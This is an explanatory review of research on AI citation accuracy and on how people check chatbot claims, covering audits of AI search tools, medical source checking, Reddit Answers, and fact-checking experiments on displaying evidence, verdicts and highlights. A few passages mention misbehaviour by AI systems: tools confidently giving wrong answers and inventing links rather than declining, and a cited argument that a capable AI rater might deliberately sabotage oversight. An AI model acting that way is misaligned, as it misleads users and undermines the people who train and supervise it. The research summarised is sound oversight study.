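Correction was still in preview in May 2026, and the service supported only English. According to Microsoft's Chinese documentation, its interface still had a version number from September 2024 and accepted texts of up to 7,500 characters. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* still offered both detection and correction in August 2026.

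### Tracing excerpts to news articles

Outside tests give a better idea of how often commercial products get sources wrong. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports one by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from every article. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in all.

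The second pass of a draft-first pipeline does a similar job, but the Tow Center's task should be easier. The tools had the source's exact words, whereas a draft is usually worded differently from its source. The researchers also used only excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

Even so, the tools tended to give wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited republished copies of an article. A copy can still support a claim, though it may hide who did the reporting. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

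The test is from early 2025 and included models as old as Grok-2, so it can't show how often current products fail. The models' tendency to answer rather than decline would still be a serious fault in any second pass, because a tool that always names a source never reports that it found no evidence.

### SourceCheckup and medical answers

*Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information from nine chatbots, found that four, including ChatGPT-5 and Grok 3, gave no references by default. All nine gave references when prompted to.

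A reader needs more than a list of references. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a real trial in adults may support a claim about a dose but be a poor guide for a child.

SourceCheckup, a pipeline from Stanford University, automates the second question. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* summarises an early version, which works in four steps:

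1. The pipeline generates medical questions like those that people ask on health forums.
2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The pipeline breaks the response into individual statements.
4. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the sources support each statement.

The researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, roughly seven per response. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources, and four of the five invented a significant proportion of theirs. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the later results show that valid links did not ensure full support, even for models that retrieved documents.

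To test the judge, the researchers compared it with doctors. It agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the judge, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose that three doctors each give the right verdict 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on

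0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of statements,

and their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, no better than a single doctor, agrees with the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88% of statements.

Stanford's result therefore supports using the judge in place of one doctor for large-scale measurement, but it doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a doctor.

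### Why well-supported statements can make poorly supported answers

A response is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If a share *p* of statements has support, each response has *n* statements and the failures are independent, the share of fully supported responses is *p*ⁿ:

| Statements supported | 5 per response | 10 per response | 20 per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
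| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If 90% of statements are supported and each response contains ten statements, about two in three responses contain at least one unsupported statement. A company could truthfully advertise the 90% figure while a critic quoted the other for the same answers.

Failures are unlikely to be independent in practice. One dead link may leave several statements in the same response without support, which concentrates the failures in fewer responses. Without the assumption of independence, the share of fully supported responses can lie anywhere between

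max(0, 1 − *n*(1 − *p*)) and *p*.

An audit has to count both the percentage of statements that are supported and the percentage of responses that are fully supported, because neither can be worked out from the other. For example, if ten responses contain ten statements each and ten of the 100 statements are unsupported, 90% of the statements are supported. But the number of fully supported responses could be anywhere from zero, if each response contains one unsupported statement, to nine, if all ten are in the same response.

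The share of supported statements matters more to someone looking up a single dose, while the share of fully supported responses matters more to a patient who depends on a whole treatment plan. The second measure also penalises long answers, and it counts a missing source for a harmless aside as heavily as a missing source for a drug interaction.

An editor that fixed half of the unsupported statements would raise *p* from 90% to 95%, and the share of fully supported ten-statement responses from 35% to 60%. This gain depends on the editor leaving supported statements alone, which several of the editors described earlier failed to do. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that checks each fact in a finished answer against its source documents and corrects the ones that fail.

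### Checking 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is a newer audit of Reddit Answers, the AI search feature of the discussion site Reddit. The system first retrieves posts and comments, then writes a single reply from them and quotes some of the comments with links. The researchers ran the second pass themselves, from outside the company.

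They based 10,000 questions on posts in 20 communities where people seek advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They submitted each question three times, then drew 2,000 atomic claims from the answers.

Goyal and colleagues compared every claim with three sets of evidence:

- the comments that the answer quotes
- the comments that it lists as sources without quoting them
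- the eight comments closest in meaning to the claim among those that the system retrieved but did not show

Two automatic verifiers judged the claims separately: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check claims against documents, and GPT-4o mini with a prompt.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck finds no support in any set | 576 | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o mini finds no support in any set | 220 | 11.0% |
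| Both find no support | 174 | 8.7% |
| At least one finds no support | 622 | 31.1% |

Comparing the sets distinguishes two kinds of failure. If only the hidden comments support a claim, the system had the evidence but didn't cite it, and a second pass could fix this by adding a link. If no set supports the claim, the system should search further, delete the claim or flag it.

The middle set adds very little, because Reddit Answers also quotes about 97% of the comments it lists. A user who has read the quotations has seen nearly everything the answer attributes to other users.

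Goyal and colleagues report the share of unsupported claims only for the three sets combined, so the size of the gaps between the sets is unknown. A claim counts as unsupported only if none of the sets supports it, so the share a reader would find unsupported by the quoted comments alone must be at least 28.8% by MiniCheck's verdicts and 11.0% by GPT-4o mini's.

The verifiers' agreement does vary by set. Goyal and colleagues measure it with kappa:

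kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.42 for the quoted comments and 0.09 for the hidden ones. A comment chosen for its similar meaning may be on the same subject without confirming or refuting the claim, so the verdict depends on how strict the verifier is. Kappa also tends to fall when one verdict is much rarer than the other, so the gap between the two scores may overstate the difference in agreement. Even so, these verdicts are not a reliable measure of how many claims had support that the system failed to display.

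The difference between 28.8% and 11.0% may come mostly from judge error. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, is 77.4% on a standard test. If it were equally accurate on both kinds here, it would wrongly flag 22.6% of the supported claims, and flagging 28.8% of all claims would imply that about 11% lack support. That is close to GPT-4o mini's figure, but this could be a coincidence, because MiniCheck's two accuracy rates may differ and every claim had three chances to pass.

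Goyal and colleagues don't treat either rate as exact, and they put more weight on the 8.7% that both verifiers rejected. They also trust the ranking of subjects more than the percentages. Finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims by either verdict, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

The uncertainty is greater for whole answers. If an answer has ten claims that fail independently, the chance that all ten have support is 40% when 8.7% of claims fail, and 2% when 31.1% do.

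A supporting comment also gives readers little indication of how far to trust a claim. First-person words such as "I" and "my" make up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments and 0.06% of those in the answers. One person's story of getting a refund can become general advice to dispute a charge, and a verifier could accept the advice because the comment addresses the same point. The reader then has to open the comment to learn that the evidence is one stranger's experience.

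The evidence can also change from one run to the next. When Goyal and colleagues repeated a question about five hours later, the system retrieved exactly the same posts in 41.8% of comparisons for large communities and 24.6% for small ones. A user who has checked the sources of one answer may therefore need to check again after asking the same question later that day.

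## Experiments on people checking claims with AI help

Once a second pass has checked a claim, the designer must decide how much of the result to show. In an example from Google DeepMind's research, the claim is that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The evidence is quotations from web pages showing that adults need 40 mg of the vitamin a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. An explanation puts the two figures together. With a verdict ("accurate") and a confidence score (95%), the reader doesn't have to work anything out. Showing more saves the reader effort but raises the risk of over-reliance, in which people accept a wrong output because they trust the system or its explanation too much.

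### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

People and AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Researchers call this human–AI complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tests for it on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

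The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check sentences much as SAFE does, and also to quote its evidence and explain its reasoning. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs with badly formatted output and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers, who did their own research, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the vote). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the workers' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. The gain is the share of sentences given to people multiplied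 by their lead:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

### Evidence without the verdict

The next experiments tested whether an AI checker could help people with the sentences for which its own confidence was low. Ten groups of about 72 workers took part. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

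| What people saw | All sentences (%) | AI verdict right (%) | AI verdict wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. This is probably because the AI can find a good page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the page can draw a better one.

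Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right, but far less accurate when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent that drop. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to significant over-reliance. A verdict alone did not lead to significant over-reliance, but accuracy still dipped when the verdict was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that giving only a verdict is safe.

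Two other displays avoided over-reliance but helped little. Showing search results without selected quotations barely changed accuracy. A "debate" display showed one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. People who saw it did no better than unaided workers even when the AI's own verdict was right, perhaps because the display had twice as much text as any other.

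Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, even though every group with AI help saw a warning that the information could be misleading. They still did worse in a further test, in which the researchers offered workers double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right.

Practice changed the results more than pay did. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing workers quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

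The study's best result was 91.3% accuracy, from combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of people who saw evidence. That was two points higher than the same combination with unaided people. But workers from earlier rounds could take part in that test, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In the later round, combining the AI with practised workers who had no help gave 90.3%.

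### Supervising models on tasks that people find hard

These findings also matter for training AI, because the scores used in reinforcement learning often come from people instead of an automatic checker. If raters miss an error, training can reward answers that only look right. The danger grows as models take on tasks that raters find difficult.

One proposed remedy, which Jain and colleagues call amplified oversight, is to give raters an AI assistant. Their results show that this could go wrong if raters copy the assistant's verdict, because its mistakes then enter the training data with a person's approval and the company learns nothing from the rater. An assistant that supplies evidence leaves more room for the rater to disagree.

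Jain and colleagues argue against relying entirely on AI raters, even though these were already more accurate on average in this study, partly because a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. They also expect this kind of research to become harder. Fact-checking is a convenient test because trained raters can establish the right answer, but researchers couldn't measure over-reliance in the same way on a task that no expert can reliably judge.

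### Faster judgements and missed errors in the CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested the simpler task of checking an AI's answers against a single document. In their experiment, 162 members of the US public judged answers about three articles on threatened animals. For example, when the question was where a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, took place, the correct answer was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

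One group received the full article. Another received the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third received an AI explanation without the article.

| Measure | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted as correct (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
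| Correct answers accepted (%), estimated | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers detected (%), estimated | 74 | 81 | 41 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations detected significantly fewer wrong answers. The estimates in the table come from the published averages. Correct answers that people accept count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. If *d* is the share of wrong answers detected,

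accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*) = 0.3(2*d* − 1)

For explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives *d* ≈ 0.41.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because most of the answers were correct, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy while still missing about six in ten errors. Its accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 89% for the group given the full article and 84% for the group given passages.

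Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they used the same model, GPT-OSS:20b, for both the answers and the explanations, and asked it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for an independent check. Explanations that gave reasons for and against an answer might do less harm.

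Retrieved passages had a different drawback, since people who saw them rejected about one in six correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to treat an answer as false when the passages were not enough to settle it.

People with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations when the answers were lists or summaries, but the groups did about equally well when the answers were places or technologies. One summary was the capercaillie study's main finding, that giving predators other food cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and more than doubled the number of chicks per hen. The false version had a 35% rise in breeding success instead. Professional data curators, who know such documents better and care more about errors, might be less inclined to accept an explanation.

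### Explanations with the evidence a click away

The CSIRO participants who read explanations could not open the article. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put explanations and evidence documents in the same window. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. All saw an AI verdict with a certainty score and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third received neither. All participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

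People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither, but the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. Putting the evidence in the same window probably helped, though participants also had a set task and only two documents to read.

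Participants who were given an explanation still read less of the evidence. In the group without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

The results don't contradict Google DeepMind's. Every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment could measure the effect of adding an explanation but not any over-reliance caused by the verdict itself. In an early trial, Warren and colleagues asked people only whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them evaluate its verdict.

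People given evidence to read may still judge it poorly. The researchers withheld the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Confidence scores and source labels

Many chatbot users never open the evidence, so designers might add a small label to show them when to be careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing.

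People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right. Among those who saw a sign of confidence, answers shown with high confidence had an average rating of 3.77, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The sign of confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect.

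After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a measurable effect on trust or overall impressions. This is to be expected, because people who know whether an answer is right don't need a label to help them judge it. In ordinary use nobody tells them, so the result doesn't show that labels are harmless. People also lost more trust in the chatbot when it had expressed high confidence in a wrong answer.

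Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 suggest one reason confidence scores are hard to use. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking its answers, while looking online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common.

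The experiment measured people's impressions, which can be a poor guide to how well they check claims. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), colour-coding raised employees' trust even though about half of the sample answer was wrong (see the section on bullet points, tags and highlights).

### How often people can correct the AI

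The gain from combining people and AI depends on how often people are right when the AI is wrong. With every term given as a share of all items,

accuracy of the combination = AI accuracy + AI errors corrected − correct AI answers replaced with wrong ones

A perfect rule for choosing between the two would make every possible correction and no harmful replacements. Jain also led two follow-up projects that tested how close real systems come to this on a wider range of tasks.

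*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached 77.8%. The best practical rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items, over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

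The AI's low confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. At Google DeepMind, people beat the AI by almost 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about, but on Xu and colleagues' 122 lowest-confidence items, the AI got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%. Those items were mostly hard for everyone, and some called for expert knowledge that the participants lacked. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

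Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, raised their accuracy on the hardest items to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People gained mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, which a combined system would already have had.

The second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found more room for improvement. In it, 416 people rated 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception by AI and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, close to the AI model Claude Sonnet's 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0%. On the test items, a perfect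 choice between Sonnet and a second AI model, Gemini, would have reached only 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for people paired with either model.

The AI help that Shi and colleagues tested appears to have reduced this potential. With one method, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. With the other, Gemini split the task into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

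| Measure | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, unaided → helped (%) | 62.5 → 61.7 | 62.5 → 64.5 |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong (%) | 36.7 → 20.6 | 36.2 → 21.8 |
| Change where the AI was right (points) | +7.3 | +11.5 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, the share that people recognised as unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with possible answers and to 84.9% with smaller tasks. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the fall.

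Neither assistant could search the web. On one set of factual questions, seeing three possible answers cut people's accuracy by 26.3 points. This suggests that plausible answers without sources can mislead people, but the experiment did not test whether sources would have prevented the drop.

Rules for choosing between people and AI did not achieve the potential gains either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of people or AI alone.

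They consider two next steps promising, showing people evidence without a verdict, as Google DeepMind did, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Neither would help with errors that people never see. In the DeepMind study, the AI checker made about 236 errors, and the combined system accepted roughly 125 of them without human review because the checker's confidence was above the cutoff.

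## Whether bullet points, tags and highlights help with checking

One proposal for laying out an answer is to put each claim on its own line, with its source and status beside it. WikiChat and DM-Lab use lists of claims because programs can easily check separate items. People don't read the way programs do, and the layout can affect how carefully they read as well as how fast.

### One claim per line

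Suppose a chatbot writes this (the answer and the sources below are invented):

> Coffee raises blood pressure for a few hours, though usually less in people who drink it every day. You should therefore avoid it for half an hour before a blood pressure reading. Decaffeinated coffee probably has no such effect.

With one self-contained claim per line, it becomes:

- Coffee raises blood pressure for a few hours. *Supported: hospital leaflet.*
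- Coffee raises blood pressure less in people who drink it every day. *Disputed: a review agrees, but a later trial found no difference.*
- People should avoid coffee for half an hour before a blood pressure reading. *Supported: clinical guideline.*
- Decaffeinated coffee does not raise blood pressure. *No source found.*

A reader who has checked the first two sentences of the paragraph may let the third one pass, or assume that a citation at the end covers everything. The missing source is hard to overlook in the list. The list also puts the disputed claim on its own line, so a reader with time for only one search can tell which claim to check.

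However, the second line omits "usually" and the fourth omits "probably", so both make stronger claims than the draft did. The first line, read alone, seems to apply equally to everyone. "Therefore" is also missing, so readers can't tell that the advice depends on the first claim.

Carefully splitting an answer into claims can keep the qualifications inside each claim, but the links between claims are harder to preserve, as in WikiChat and DM-Lab. The status labels are also verdicts on the claims, which can lead to over-reliance.

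### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Colour can link parts of a text without breaking it up. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, which builds on the common practice of having a model write out its reasoning. The model is given eight worked examples, then repeats the user's question with numbered tags around the key facts. It puts matching tags in its reasoning where it uses those facts. A program turns the tags into coloured highlights, which link the reasoning to the question but not to any outside source.

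One test question asks how many pairs of lions will be in a field after 13 months if it starts with one permanently infertile pair and every fertile pair produces another pair each month. A small model trained on ordinary reasoning doubled the number each month and answered 8,192. The same model trained on tagged reasoning accounted for the infertility and answered one. Prompting larger models to use tags also raised their accuracy, by an average of 2 to 11 percentage points depending on the type of task.

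Nguyen and colleagues tested whether highlights help readers by asking 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them. Everyone had at most two minutes per answer.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 47.3 | 62.4 |
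| Correct answers judged correctly (%) | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| Wrong answers judged correctly (%) | 54.8 | 72.2 |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but students accepted 45% of wrong answers with them and 28% without. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so they seem to have been more willing to accept answers in general. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 51 percentage points without highlights to 39 with them, so students were worse at telling the two apart when they had highlights.

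The harm is also better established than the benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size and the published standard deviations describe differences between students, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the gain on correct answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise overall accuracy. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, the change in percentage points is

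5.66*p* − 17.38(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is above about 75%. With 90 correct answers out of 100, overall accuracy would rise by about 3.4 points. But readers would accept 4.5 of the ten wrong answers instead of 2.8. For a user who mainly wants to avoid acting on an error, that is a poor exchange.

A likely reason is that a highlight shows where a number came from, and readers may take this as a sign that the model used it properly. If a question gives a price of $12 and a quantity of 5, an answer that adds them instead of multiplying can still highlight both numbers correctly. Colour-coding also raised trust in the study by Do and colleagues.

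### Finding the faulty step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had better results with highlights that were part of a larger redesign. They compared four ways to present the solution to a school mathematics problem:

- **Plain text** gave the reasoning step by step in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text** revealed one highlighted step at a time.
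- **The code-like format** gave each step as a line of simple program code.
- **The graph** showed quantities as boxes, joined by lines for the operations between them.

One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. In a graph, the 5-foot width and 10-foot length would both lead to the area of 50 square feet, so a reader could see which values produced it. All three interactive formats also kept the problem in view beside the solution, with a summary of its key numbers and a fixed colour for each quantity.

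The researchers used solutions with nine kinds of planted errors, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Each of 125 students saw one format and reviewed ten solutions, with no time limit. They had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdict (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
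| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

Every student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than any group's average. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a format helps people tell good reasoning from bad. Naming the faulty step is harder to do by luck because the solutions had four to seven steps, and students did this significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text.

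Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment gives little information about false alarms. Most answers are right in ordinary use, so a format that made people suspicious of everything would waste their time. No two formats differed significantly in speed. Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is probably a mistake for at least two of the three.

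Highlights accompanied worse error detection in Nguyen and colleagues' study and better detection in Zhou and colleagues' study. The task may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' students had to say where the error was, which gave them a reason to examine each step, and after several wrong solutions they may have expected another. Nguyen and colleagues' students only had to accept or reject an answer within two minutes. The interactive formats also had several other features, so it is unclear how much the colours contributed.

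Neither study involved sources. Readers can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the calculation, but they can't tell from the formatting that a date is wrong.

### Justifications that help readers catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that would show whether a layout merely makes people agree. They define *error verifiability* as how well a model's justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct. A rater judges the answer alone, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The score, called balanced verifiability, is the plain average of raters' accuracy with the justification across four groups.

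Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 90 of them correct:

| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Correct | Rejected | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 4 | 1 (25%) |

The rater is right about 87 of the 100 answers. But balanced verifiability is

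(0.95 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.60

because the ten wrong answers carry as much weight as the 90 correct ones. A rater who accepted everything would have 90% accuracy but a score of only 0.50, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues used this measure to compare several ways of rewriting justifications from three small open models. The prompt for one rewrite, which resembles the one-claim-per-line format, requires numbered, self-contained steps, each with exactly one calculation, factual claim or deduction. In another, a program extracts the claims, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each one, and a visible note follows any claim it considers incorrect or cannot verify. A third points out where the answer disagrees with alternative answers to the same question.

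The table shows the change in balanced verifiability. Each range covers three models on two sets of questions.

| Rewrite | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| Disagreements with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model | – | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Numbered steps had no consistent effect, but on simple arithmetic problems they lowered the score for all three models, mainly because raters missed more errors. Raters had accepted some of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers when shown no justification. They caught 56% of these after reading the original justification and 38% after reading the numbered steps.

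The averages can also hide that raters became more willing to accept answers, both right and wrong. On one set of factual questions, numbered steps raised the score of the model Tulu 3.1 8B by 0.013. But the share of its wrong answers that raters caught fell by 6 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other. The score rose because raters accepted more of the correct answers they had at first rejected, an increase of 17 percentage points. Highlights had affected the students' judgements in much the same way.

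Notes from the stronger model helped in all six comparisons, and the gains on general academic questions came mostly from raters rejecting wrong answers they had at first accepted. Unlike numbering, which only rearranges the response, these notes add information, but they give verdicts without evidence. The stronger model was given the question and the full response but no search results, so the method is closer to Chain-of-Verification with a better checker than to RARR. An average gain also doesn't show what happens when the checker is wrong, which is when verdicts did the most harm in Google DeepMind's experiments.

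Hedging answers based on the model's own confidence did little. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, including asking the model for a score, and rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain. In most cases, hedging all or none of the answers worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. If confidence were a good guide to errors, hedging only some of them would have worked better. A reader learns little from "probably" if the model is as likely to add it to a true claim as to a false one.

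The problem may grow as models improve. On the academic questions, raters later caught 48% of the wrong answers they had first accepted from the small model OLMo 2 7B, but only 5% of those from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. This may be because stronger models write more convincing justifications, though their remaining errors are probably also harder to detect.

All these scores come from three rater models, which had no access to sources. They could reason briefly when they saw only the answer, but had to give a verdict immediately after reading a justification. To check whether such raters judge like people, the researchers had 19 students judge 40 answers to competition mathematics problems without notes, calculators or searches. The students were right 83.6% of the time with only the answer and 80.9% with the justification. They agreed moderately with the rater models, with a kappa of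 about 0.5 in each condition.

The students saw only mathematics, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to numbered steps or error notes in factual answers. Someone who can open a source might also use a numbered list differently from a model that can only reread the list.

### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a layout that does give readers access to the sources. PaperTrail answers questions about a set of research papers. Before anyone uses it, a language model extracts the claims from every paper, and a program finds the passages that relate to each claim. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims, which the system then matches with the claims in the papers.

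The user sees the answer with its claims marked and can click one to open a card with the matching claim from a paper and the evidence for it. A second group of cards, in red, shows relevant claims that are in the papers but not in the answer, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. An ordinary list of an answer's claims cannot show these omissions.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler interface highlighted sentences in the answer and showed the source text when users clicked them. Participants edited a machine-written comparison of four papers on Mars exploration in one task and a defence of one paper against likely criticism in the other. The drafts were about 300 words long.

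| Measure | Sentence highlights | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the other differences were not. The similarity score is much like RARR's but counts changes to words instead of characters. By this measure, participants who had become more wary of the model left about as much of its text unchanged as before.

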